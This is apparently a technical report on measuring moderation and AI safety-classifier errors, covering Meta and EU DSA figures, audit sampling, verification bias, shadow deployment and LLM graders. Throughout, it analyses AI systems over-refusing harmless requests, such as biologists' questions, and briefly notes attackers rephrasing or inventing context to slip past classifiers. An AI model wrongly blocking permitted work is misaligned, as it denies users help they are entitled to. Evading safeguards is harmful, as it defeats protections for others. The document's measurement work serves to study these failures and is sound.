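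By the end of March, Meta had halved its mistakes in the US. In August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a reduction of more than 75% "on a weekly basis". Both reductions appear to be in the number of mistakes, not the error rate. If a platform removes 1,000 posts a day, 150 of them wrongly, and then cuts removals to 500 with the same accuracy, it will make 75 mistakes a day, but 15% of its removals will still be wrong. Meta reported acting on less content in a range of policy areas, which probably explains some of the reduction.

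### The share of removals that are wrong

In December 2025, Meta began publishing its global precision, an estimate of the share of removed items that were real violations. Reviewers label a sample of removed items to produce the estimate (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). Two people may label the same item, and a third settles disagreements. This is a form of random audit, so it can find wrongful removals that nobody appealed.

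Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. They were above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). About 9% of Facebook's removals were therefore wrong, compared with 10% to 20% of Meta's removals in December 2024. The drop could be anywhere from slight to more than half. The two estimates may cover different removals, since the earlier one left out spam attacks and Meta's description of the newer measure doesn't mention doing so.

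Spam strongly affects a platform's overall precision because there is so much of it. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) says that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter but fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement. If 300 million spam removals were 95% correct and 10 million violence removals were only 60% correct, overall precision would be 93.9%. If every violence removal were correct, it would rise only to 95.2%. Meta measures precision separately for each type of harm when it estimates the number of wrongful removals, but the headline figures cover each platform as a whole.

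The same mistakes look much rarer as a share of everything people post. Meta estimated that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025, which is close to a false-positive rate because nearly all posts are harmless. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* puts the counts at more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or over half a million a day in total.

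### Did more harmful content get through?

Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of all content views that go to content violating its rules. Each report mostly describes prevalence as consistent with the previous report, but the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose substantially over several reports.

| Period | What Meta reported about wrongful removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
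|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10–20% of removals may be mistakes | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes halved | about 0.09% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | higher, no figure given |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% of Facebook removals | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Rate unchanged, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 9% of Facebook removals | 0.20–0.21% |

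Prevalence in this category roughly tripled in 18 months. Meta attributed part of the early rise to its work on reducing mistakes and said in August 2025 that it had taken steps to limit the effect. Higher thresholds would be expected to produce fewer false positives and more misses. But Meta also cited an increase in the sharing of such content, real-world events, and new training for reviewers that changed how they labelled the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next report, so the last row may not be strictly comparable with the others.

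During the bug in the fourth quarter, the number of false positives more than doubled for what Meta called "a very brief period", and an average can obscure such a short increase.

The prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook, by contrast, fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, after Meta deployed large language models to catch content that its existing systems had missed. Overall precision didn't fall, which suggests that the new models may separate harmful from harmless content better, but it's hard to be sure without a precision figure for nudity alone.

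### Critics on both sides

The digital rights group EFF had long criticised Meta for removing too much. In January 2025, it welcomed, in theory, Meta's plans to rely less on automated flags and add staff to review appeals, but it doubted that Meta would carry them out carefully. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worried that Meta would remove too little. In *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025), it calculated that Meta could stop enforcing its rules in 97% of key areas, including hate speech, and complained that Meta had not adequately explained the changes.

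Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reported the group's later finding that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta's prevalence data stayed consistent in most areas. They could both be right, because the group counted comments, while Meta measures views, and only views of content that its current rules forbid. Meta changed its hate speech rules in January 2025. If the new rules allow a comment that the old ones prohibited, it no longer adds to prevalence, and removing it would now count as a mistake.

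Complaints about wrongful removals have continued. In July 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only to more AI. By November, Meta employees were reporting wrongful deletions, according to *Meta-Beschäftigte werfen der KI-Moderation falsche Löschungen vor* (Dobler, 2026). Meta's precision figure counts pieces of content, so it may not capture these bans, and a person who is banned can lose years of posts. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has for the first time taken up the company's approach to disabling accounts.

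The Oversight Board also overturns Meta's decisions to leave content up, as in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, which concerned a deepfake of a local politician that contained hate speech against refugees.

### What EU law requires

Meta chose which of these global figures to publish. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act obliges platforms to report on their errors:

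- Article 15 requires regular reports that include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, as well as the number of complaints and reversals.
- Article 17 requires a platform to give the user reasons whenever it restricts content, and to say whether it used automation.
- Article 20 requires an internal complaints procedure, and forbids platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone.
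- Article 42 requires platforms with more than 45 million EU users to report every six months and to break down the accuracy figures by official language.

At first, each platform reported in its own way, which made comparison difficult. Since July 2025, platforms have had to use the templates in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), where they report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. The false-positive rate is listed only as an example of what a platform may discuss in its written description.

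The template also has platforms report all three measures "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense if taken literally. In a sample of only removed posts, the classifier can't have missed anything, so recall would always be 100% and accuracy would equal precision. A platform has to include posts it didn't remove, and it largely decides which ones.

### Comparing the first harmonised reports

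The first reports in the new format appeared in 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared eight platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* and found near-perfect scores on most measures. But each measure has a different denominator: automated removals for precision, posts that break the rules for recall, and all tested posts for accuracy.

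With accuracy *A*, precision *P* and recall *R*, one can work out what share of the tested posts broke the rules, *b*:

*b* = (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*]

The numerator is the share of all tested posts that the classifier got wrong. The denominator is the number of errors, both misses and false positives, per post that broke the rules. The last column of the table uses this formula and assumes that a platform's three figures come from the same test.

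| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Tested posts that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |

YouTube's accuracy is almost no help in judging its classifiers, because a system that removed no posts would also have scored 98.9%. YouTube's recall implies that automation caught about one in 670 of the posts that broke the rules. Either YouTube's automated systems remove very little by themselves, or the company measured recall against a much broader set of posts than other platforms did.

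TikTok seems to have tested its systems almost entirely on posts that broke its rules. Judging by its figures, the systems wrongly flagged about half of the few harmless posts in the test. The rate for ordinary videos may be lower, since the harmless posts in the test may have been ones that already looked suspicious. Snapchat's figures can't all come from one test, because with the precision and recall it reports, accuracy could not be much below 90%. They may be averages over several systems.

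Meta also published a global precision figure for Facebook for the same half-year. It was just over 90%, compared with 96% in the EU report, so the share of wrong removals was more than twice as high. The EU figure is for automated moderation, while the global one includes mistakes by human reviewers and covers many more countries.

Automated systems with high precision can still make many mistakes. Drecksler (2026) reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review. If precision was still 97.6%, about 2.3 million of the automated removals were wrong.

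The breakdown by language could reveal problems that an average hides, such as a classifier that works well in German but badly in Maltese. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

### Why a reversal rate is not a false-positive rate

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. Users had contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own appeal procedures, according to Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026), so the platforms themselves judged about 30% of the contested decisions to be wrong.

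A platform's reversal rate covers only the removals that users appealed, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of all removals were wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 2% of the removals (20,000), and the platform reverses 30% of those (6,000). Nobody has rechecked the other 980,000. If all of those were correct, 0.6% of all removals were wrong. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, 30% were. The appeals alone aren't enough to determine where in that range the actual error rate falls.

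If an audit found that 10% of a platform's 1 million removals were wrong, close to Meta's global estimate for Facebook, there would be 100,000 wrongful removals. Appeals that uncovered 6,000 of them would have found only 6%. If the platform had a billion harmless posts, the false-positive rate would be 0.01%.

The reversal rate also depends on who appeals. Some people appeal even though they know they broke the rules, while others don't appeal even when they are sure they followed them. If a platform makes appealing harder, the people who persist may have the strongest cases, so the reversal rate could rise while the number of known errors falls. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's procedures for challenging moderation decisions don't comply with the Act, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

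A fall in reversals is hard to interpret. Meta reported fewer appeals and fewer restored posts in early 2025, which could result from a lower error rate or from fewer removals at the same error rate.

Users can also take a dispute to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube among the platforms the centre covers. According to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, the centre's first report showed that it had overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it ruled on. It decided some of these cases by default because the platform hadn't sent the disputed content. YouTube had sent no content, and the centre had ruled on only 29 of more than 340 eligible YouTube disputes. The centre also hears complaints about posts that a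 platform left up, so some of the overturned decisions had wrongly left a post up. Internal complaints can include such cases too.

Calculating the share of removals that were reversed requires a reliable count of removals, and the two EU sources often disagree. Trujillo and colleagues compared the platforms' reports with the public database of reasons given under Article 17. YouTube's report lists 29.95 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, excluding ads, while the database lists 170,000. For the same number of reversals, the database figure would give a reversal rate more than 170 times as high. The database also cannot reliably separate automated mistakes from human ones. Facebook reports extensive automated moderation but marked none of its database entries as fully automated.

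## How to measure over-refusal in a running system

To estimate how often a system wrongly refuses ordinary users, a developer has to draw a random sample of live traffic and have someone judge it against the written policy. Appeals don't show this rate, and neither do tests built from harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A few hundred labels can give a good estimate of false positives, but estimating how many harmful requests the system misses takes far more work. Some of the harm from over-refusal never appears in the traffic.

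### Deciding what to count

Suppose 100,000 people have a million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) with a model in a month, and the classifier wrongly flags 450 of them. If every false flag affects a different person, 0.45% of users get one. If thirty people get fifteen each, only 0.03% of users are affected, but the product barely works for them. The rate per exchange is 0.045% in both cases, so a developer should also publish the rate per user. For agents, the rate per session matters more, because one block can stop a long task.

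The false-positive rate for a single field has to be calculated from the number of exchanges in that field. If 300 of the 450 false flags are on exchanges about advanced biology, and 2,000 exchanges concern that subject, its false-positive rate is about 15%. The developer has to search all traffic to find those 2,000 exchanges, for instance with a separate topic classifier, because the flagged exchanges include only some of them.

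The developer should count classifier blocks, fallbacks and the guarded model's own refusals separately, because a fallback that produces a good answer inconveniences the user much less than a refusal. The guarded model would have refused some blocked requests anyway, and correcting the classifier won't help those users. The developer can find such cases by sending a sample of wrongly blocked requests to the model with the classifier switched off.

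### The audit

1. The developer keeps the classifier, its threshold and the written policy unchanged for the period of the audit, say a month.
2. It draws one random sample from the flagged exchanges and another from the unflagged ones, and records what share of each group it drew.
3. It mixes the samples and hides the classifier's decisions from the reviewers. An answer that stops in mid-sentence would reveal a block, so the guarded model may have to complete those answers offline.
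4. Two reviewers judge each exchange against the policy, and a third settles disagreements. Because nearly everything they read will be harmless, the developer can add some known harmful exchanges to check that they are still paying attention.
5. The developer weights the results back to all traffic.

The weighting uses a simple formula. If group *h* contains *N*ₕ exchanges, and reviewers find *x*ₕ errors among the *n*ₕ they read, then

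estimated errors = Σₕ *N*ₕ × *x*ₕ / *n*ₕ

For false positives, only the flagged group counts, and for misses only the unflagged group. The standard error for one group, with *p*ₕ = *x*ₕ/*n*ₕ, is

*N*ₕ × √[(1 − *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ) × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ]

Suppose the classifier flags 500 of the million exchanges. Reviewers read 200 of the flagged ones and 5,000 of the others.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
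| All exchanges | 500 | 999,500 |
| Exchanges reviewed | 200 | 5,000 |
| Errors found | 180 harmless | 0 harmful |
| Exchanges that each reviewed one represents | 2.5 | about 200 |
| Estimated errors | 450 false positives | 0 misses |
| 95% range | roughly 430 to 470 | 0 to about 600 |

The estimate of 450 false positives, or 0.045% of traffic, is accurate to within about 5% after only 200 labels. The reviewers read 25 times as many unflagged exchanges and learned much less from them. If a share π of unflagged exchanges were harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* would be (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*:

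π = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

The limit for 5,000 exchanges is 0.06%, which allows for up to 600 misses. About 50 of the 500 flags are correct, so the classifier might be catching all of the harmful exchanges or only 8% of them.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many labels it takes to estimate the share of unflagged items that are harmful. If that share is 0.1%, estimating it to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 labels. If a classifier missed only 100 harmful exchanges in a million, the same formula would require about 960,000 labels, so reviewers would have to read nearly all the exchanges.

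Wei and colleagues reduced the labelling needed by sorting unflagged comments into groups with a second classifier. They labelled a few from each group, then concentrated on the groups where the labels varied most. This saved up to half the labels on a collection of news-site comments, and between 15% and 42% in six Reddit communities. A poor second classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still judge a random sample from every group.

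Sorting by score may save less review work when harm is very rare. Suppose 9,500 of the unflagged exchanges have fairly high scores, and reviewers find 20 harmful ones in a sample of 1,000. That suggests about 190 misses among the 9,500. If reviewers then read 4,000 of the 990,000 low-scoring exchanges and find no harmful ones, the low-scoring group could still contain more than 700 misses. Sorting by score helps reviewers find misses near the threshold efficiently, but it can't rule out misses that both classifiers score as safe.

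Even a small check of unflagged items is better than none. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) reports a check of 400 Reddit comments that its classifiers had not flagged. Human labelers found that five of them, or 1.25%, broke the communities' norms. The paper describes its miss rate as near zero, but at 1.25%, a million unflagged comments would include 12,500 violations. With only five cases to go on, the true number could be anywhere from about 4,000 to 29,000. The paper's final estimates include this uncertainty.

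An audit that oversamples some conversations can produce very misleading rates if it doesn't weight each group by its share of traffic. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) compared labels from different models in a study at Cisco. For each category, the study sampled 200 conversations that Cisco's system had flagged as potentially harmful and 1,000 that it hadn't. For harassment, flagged conversations made up a sixth of the sample but only 0.88% of traffic. If two models disagreed on 20 of those 200 conversations and on none of the rest, the raw disagreement rate would be 1.7%, but the weighted rate would be about 0.09%.

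### Verification bias

Developers often check only flagged exchanges, or check far more of them than unflagged ones. If they calculate error rates from the checked exchanges alone, the results have verification bias, a problem best known from medicine. Doctors rarely biopsy someone whose scan looks normal, so they know little about the disease that scans miss. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

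Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients.

| | Biopsy found disease | Biopsy found none | No biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Normal scan | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%, and wrongly flagged 25 of 60 healthy people, or 42%. Begg and Greenes proposed the standard correction in 1983. It assumes that patients without a biopsy resemble those with the same scan result who had one. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had the disease, which implies about 67 cases among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had it, which implies 50 cases among all 400 with normal scans. By this estimate, the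 scan caught only 67 of 117 cases, or 57%, and wrongly flagged 33 of 383 healthy people, or 9%. The uncorrected figures greatly overstated both how often the scan detected disease and how often it wrongly flagged healthy people.

This correction applies the audit formula to each row, and it fails if anything other than the test result affects who gets checked. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends checking a random share of people with negative results. In the authors' own prostate cancer study, 221 participants had negative results on all three screening tests. Only one of them had a biopsy, which he got because software had flagged something suspicious on his scan. Under the Begg and Greenes method, the estimate for the other 220 depended on his result.

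A random sample of flags gives an unbiased estimate of precision, unlike a sample of appealed flags. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a test's predictive values, which include precision, stay unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets checked, but not if other information about the patient also affects that choice. Appeals don't meet this condition because users decide which flags get checked.

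Even a correct method gives unstable results when reviewers find very few misses. In the example from Cronin and Vickers, finding one diseased patient instead of two among those with normal scans raises the corrected catch rate from 77% to 87%. The catch rate in the audit of a million exchanges is far less stable. With no misses in the sample of 5,000, the estimate is 100%. A single miss would represent about 200 misses overall and lower the estimate to 20%. The false-positive rate would hardly change, because it depends on the flagged sample and the total number of harmless exchanges, which is close to a million either way.

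### Comparing two versions on the same traffic

Before replacing a classifier, the developer can run the new version in shadow deployment while the old one still makes the decisions. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual first step, sometimes followed by a canary deployment, in which the new version decides for a small share of traffic, then for more if nothing goes wrong.

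Live traffic can reveal problems that earlier tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared isolated tests with shadow deployment for software updates to AI agents with physical bodies. Shadow deployment revealed an average of 17 further cases per run in which an update had changed policy-related behaviour, and 8 cases of unstable retrying that no isolated test had caught. Isolated tests found all the cases of worse recovery from failure, so shadow deployment supplements them. The benefit may be smaller for a classifier, which is a simpler component.

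Running both versions on the same traffic also lets evaluators compare them without knowing how many harmful exchanges both missed. Suppose the old version flags 500 of the million exchanges, the new one flags 200, and reviewers read every exchange that either version flagged.

| | Exchanges | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions flag | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Only the old version flags | 350 | 330 | 20 |
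| Only the new version flags | 50 | 35 | 15 |

The old version has 450 false positives and 50 correct flags, and the new one has 155 and 45. Both false-positive rates have the same denominator, the number of harmless exchanges, so it cancels out:

new rate / old rate = 155 / 450 = 0.34

The false-positive rate has fallen by about two-thirds. The total number of harmful exchanges cancels out in the same way, so the new version catches 90% (45/50) as many harmful exchanges as the old one. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) describes this approach for medical trials that verify only positive results. *Comparison of a guaiac and an immunochemical faecal occult blood test* used such a ratio to compare two bowel cancer tests. All 20,322 participants took both tests, and only the 1,615 with at least one positive result needed a colonoscopy.

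If the developer wants only the difference between the versions, reviewers can skip the exchanges that both flagged. Among the other 400, the new version has 295 fewer false positives and five fewer correct flags. The drop in false positives is far too large to be chance. The difference in correct flags may be chance, because a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would occur about half the time if the versions were equally good at catching harm. The same comparison for Fable 5's biology classifier would help show whether its 85% drop in fallbacks came with new misses. Attack tests would still be necessary, since a month of traffic may contain few serious attempts to get past the classifier.

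Results from shadow deployment need two adjustments. If the old version stops an answer after 40 tokens, the new version can't score the rest, so it may seem to pass an answer that it would have blocked later. The guarded model can complete these answers offline so that the new version can score them in full. The new version's flags also have no effect in shadow deployment, so a conversation that a live block would have ended may collect several more flags. Counting only the first flag in each conversation avoids counting these extra flags.

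A canary deployment assigns different people to each version, which makes the versions harder to compare. van de Ven and colleagues reanalysed a cervical cancer trial in which women withdrew more often when a health worker had to take the sample than when they could take it themselves. If the women who withdrew had a higher risk of disease, the two groups were no longer comparable. In a canary deployment, biologists might likewise stop using the version that blocks them more, and their departure would lower its false-positive rate.

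### Old mistakes and fresh samples

A fixed set of past false positives works as a regression test, a check that old errors have not come back. If an earlier version wrongly blocked 400 requests and the new one allows 380 of them, the developer knows which 20 still need attention. But this 95% pass rate does not estimate the share of false positives removed from live traffic, because the developer trained the new version on these requests or similar ones.

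Some of the 400 requests would probably have passed after retraining even without the new training examples. Scores vary between training runs, and the set contains only requests that one version happened to score too high, so many of those near the threshold would fall below it in another run. Retraining a control version on the old data would show how many of the 400 pass without the new examples.

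To estimate the improvement, the developer needs a random sample that was not used to choose the new categories, write the examples or set the threshold. It should come from later traffic and, ideally, from different users, because one person may send many versions of the same question. Once the developer uses errors from this sample for training, they need a new sample for the next round and can add the old one to the regression test.

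Berlin and Swanda used both kinds of test when they revised written definitions of harm. After each change, they ran the new definition on the same test set to check that it had fixed the problem without causing others. For each release, they drew on disagreements in a new sample of production traffic, and for the final evaluation they used two public datasets they had not used in the revisions. On one of these, the miss rate for harassment fell from 65% to 48%, and the false-positive rate fell from 1.7% to 1.2%. The dataset has only 392 conversations, so the drop in the false-positive rate amounts to roughly two fewer false positives and could easily be chance.

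The sample also has to resemble the traffic that the classifier will screen. Two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested were equally strict on WildChat, but one refused almost twice as much production traffic as the other. Changes in traffic between the measurements may explain some of this gap.

### Who decides what was harmless

An audit's accuracy depends on its labels, and people often disagree about them. Berlin and Swanda asked annotators to label requests from HarmBench, a public collection of mostly harmful prompts, using detailed definitions, one of which was over 300 lines long. The researchers then gave the same definitions to three large language models. The table shows how many of every 1,000 conversations did not get a unanimous label.

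| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

Much of the human disagreement came from people following their intuition instead of the document. For example, the definition of non-violent crime covered piracy, but three of the four annotators didn't flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free. About 100 similar cases had the same problem. The models' labels were more consistent, but they can still be wrong if the models share a mistake.

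The definition can matter more than the choice of reviewer. Berlin and Swanda write in their introduction that small differences in definition can change flag rates by an order of magnitude, though their experiments measured disagreement between labels rather than flag rates. One model labeled the HarmBench conversations using six definitions of non-violent crime, including those of OpenAI and Llama Guard 3. When these six sets of labels and the human annotators' labels were compared in pairs, they disagreed on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations. For hate speech, which is easier to define briefly, the range was 3 to 20. Disagreement would be much lower on ordinary traffic, where most conversations are clearly harmless.

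Reviewers need the deployed system's own policy to judge whether a flag is an error. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) notes that in practice "safe" means whatever the deployed classifier doesn't flag, even though the company using it may have a different written policy. If reviewers adopt the classifier's definition, they will find few errors however badly it follows the policy. The policy also has to specify whether it forbids harmful intent or harmful content. When a user asks for a defamatory message and the model declines, the intent is harmful but the conversation contains no harmful answer. Flagging that conversation is correct if the policy forbids harmful intent, but a false positive if it forbids only harmful content.

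Using a model as a grader makes large audits affordable, but its mistakes may match the classifier's. In the Cisco study, the small model GPT-5.4 Nano was stricter than the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 in 93% of the cases where they disagreed. It reacted to harmful keywords and ignored the exceptions later in the definition. A grader like this will confirm many of a classifier's false positives if the classifier has the same weakness.

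The developer can correct for a grader's errors by having people label some of the same exchanges. Let *s* be the share of truly harmless flags that the grader calls harmless, and *r* the share of truly harmful ones that it calls harmful. Then

true harmless share = (grader's harmless share + *r* − 1) / (*s* + *r* − 1)

Suppose the grader correctly labels 80% of harmless flags (*s*) and 90% of harmful ones (*r*), and it calls 73% of the 500 flags harmless. That gives a raw count of 365 false positives, but correcting for the grader's errors raises the estimate to 90%, or 450. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, with a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in both the human-labelled sample and the main one. If only 20 of 200 human-labelled flags are harmful, the estimate of *r* depends on those 20.

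Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against using one set of corrections for two different models, and the same danger applies to two versions of a classifier. Retraining may remove the obvious false positives and leave the difficult ones, which the grader also gets wrong. In the earlier comparison, the new version had 155 false positives among 200 flags. If the grader labelled only 60% of these as harmless, but the developer used the old figure of 80%, the formula would give about 111. False positives would appear to have fallen by 75%, when they had fallen by 66%.

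In a test with biology questions, Fiedler found that applying the same correction to two models could even rank the less accurate one first with high confidence. The denominator of the formula, *s* + *r* − 1, measures the grader's quality, and a small value magnifies every error. For one grader in that test, the denominator was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Fiedler advises reporting its value for each model and the difference between the two before trusting any corrected comparison.

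Model graders are even less reliable for counting misses, because harm is so rare that most of the misses they flag could be false alarms. People have to confirm each one. A grader can still save work by selecting exchanges for people to read, provided people also read a random sample of the exchanges it labels safe.

### People and requests missing from the logs

Some users rephrase a blocked request until it passes. If a harmless request passes on the second try, the log contains one false positive and one correct decision, so half of that person's requests appear to have gone well. The developer can group a blocked request with similar ones sent shortly afterward and count the group as one attempt. The share of these attempts that eventually succeed shows how often a false positive only delayed the user. Some successful attempts will come from attackers, so reviewers have to judge these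 exchanges too.

Other users leave, or never ask because colleagues have told them that the model refuses such questions. Over-refusal can then appear to fall without any change to the classifier. If half of the biologists in the earlier example stopped using the model, their 300 false positives would drop to about 150, and the total would fall from 450 to 300. The false-positive rate within biology would stay at 15%, which is another reason to measure fields separately and to track the number of requests in each.

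A developer can look outside its main logs for requests that users stopped sending after being refused. It could pay biologists to submit the questions that come up in their normal work, including those they would no longer bother to ask. It could also run the classifier in shadow deployment on traffic to an older model with fewer restrictions, which some of those users may have switched to. Neither source would give a random sample of the users who left, but both would include requests that the main logs lack.

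Privacy rules keep some exchanges out of review, such as those of customers whose data Anthropic has agreed not to retain. Suppose 100 of 500 flags come from customers whose text the developer can't read, and reviewers find that 360 of the other 400 are harmless. The total number of false positives could be from 360 to 460. It would be about 450 if the unread flags were similar to the rest, but customers with strict privacy terms may include hospitals and drug companies, whose requests are unusually likely to set off a biology classifier. The customers' own staff could review a random sample and send back only the counts, which would narrow the range without revealing the text.

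## What retraining on past false positives cannot fix

A developer that audits its classifier carefully and retrains it every month will still have some false positives. Some fall in categories too small for reviewers to notice. Others are requests that harmless and harmful users word the same way, so the classifier cannot learn to tell those users apart. Retraining can also cause new errors, including harmful requests that the classifier fails to block and the developer is unlikely to see.

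### Many small categories

Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks requests in 1,000 harmless categories, and the number of false positives in each is proportional to 1/rank. The second-largest category then has half as many as the largest, and the tenth has a tenth as many. The largest *k* categories hold this share of the total:

share = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000)

| Categories | Share of all false positives |
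|---|---|
| Largest 10 | 39% |
| Next 90 | 30% |
| Remaining 900 | 31% |

This result is only illustrative and depends heavily on the assumed pattern. If each category's share of false positives were proportional to 1/rank² instead, the ten largest categories would hold 94% of them, and a few rounds of retraining would nearly eliminate them.

Under the 1/rank pattern, small categories are also hard to find. In the audit example, the classifier made 500 flags a month, of which 450 were false positives, and reviewers read 200 of the flags. They would see about 24 false positives a month from the largest category, but one every four months from the hundredth-largest and one every 21 months from the five-hundredth.

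The strongest counterargument is that the developer may not need to find every category. Reviewers sort requests by subject, but a single learned association, such as treating "toxin" as a sign of harm, can cause false positives in dozens of subjects. If fixing the largest ten categories also removed half of the false positives in the other 990, the total would fall by about 70% instead of 39%.

Xue and colleagues found that models that answer requests were more likely to refuse a harmless one the closer its meaning was to phrases they had learned to associate with refusal. The pattern held when the researchers reworded the requests to different degrees. This is some evidence that weakening one of these associations should help with many requests that aren't in the training data.

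The benefit of retraining may not spread very far. Training on FalseReject, for instance, helped much less on OR-Bench than on FalseReject's own test. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) reports that rewording a request slightly, without changing its meaning, can make a model refuse what it had accepted. Retraining might therefore not fix even the whole category it was meant for.

### The same words from different people

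*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) uses the example of someone asking which documents are needed to verify a person's identity. The question could come from a notary preparing for a signing or from someone planning to impersonate another person. A classifier that sees only the text has to treat both requests the same way.

The lowest cost such a classifier can achieve follows from the comparison that explained Fable 5's safety margin, with *H* and *C* again the costs of a miss and a wrong block. Allowing a text costs *pH* per request on average and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is now the share of its senders who mean harm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule of choosing whichever decision has the lower expected cost. If *P*(*x*) is the share of all requests that consist of text *x*, even a perfect classifier of text can't do better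 than

minimum cost = Σₓ *P*(*x*) × min[*p*(*x*)*H*, (1 − *p*(*x*))*C*]

Blocking a random fraction of the requests doesn't help, because the expected loss is always between the loss from allowing them all and the loss from blocking them all.

Suppose 1,000 people send the same question about a virus, and two of them mean harm. In the table, one wrong block has a penalty of 1.

| Cost of one miss | Cost of allowing everyone | Cost of blocking everyone | Lowest possible cost |
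|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 998 | 200 |
| 499 | 998 | 998 | 998 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 998 | 998 |

If 1,000 people send the same question, two of them with harmful intent, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the best available classifier blocks everyone, including the 998 harmless senders. Retraining on their requests as harmless examples could make the classifier allow the question, but the total harm from its errors would then roughly double. If reviewers label some copies harmless and others harmful, the labels conflict, as they did near the boundary in Anthropic's data.

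Harmful and harmless requests overlap less when they are longer, because longer requests usually reveal more about the sender's purpose. But Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that an attacker can invent any context that a user types. Attackers can therefore deliberately create overlap by imitating harmless users.

Developers of spam filters ran into a similar limit with "gray mail", messages that some people consider spam and others want. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) concluded that even an optimal filter would do badly on such mail unless it took each user's preferences into account. Adding a simple model of those preferences caught up to 40% more spam. A safety classifier can't rely on what users say they want in the way a spam filter generally can, because users gain nothing by lying to a spam filter.

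*Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007) found that the most reliable way to learn to recognise gray mail was to look for mass mailings that users had labelled inconsistently. A developer could similarly look for nearly identical requests that reviewers label differently. More training examples won't resolve those cases, so it makes sense to remove them from the retraining loop and handle them another way.

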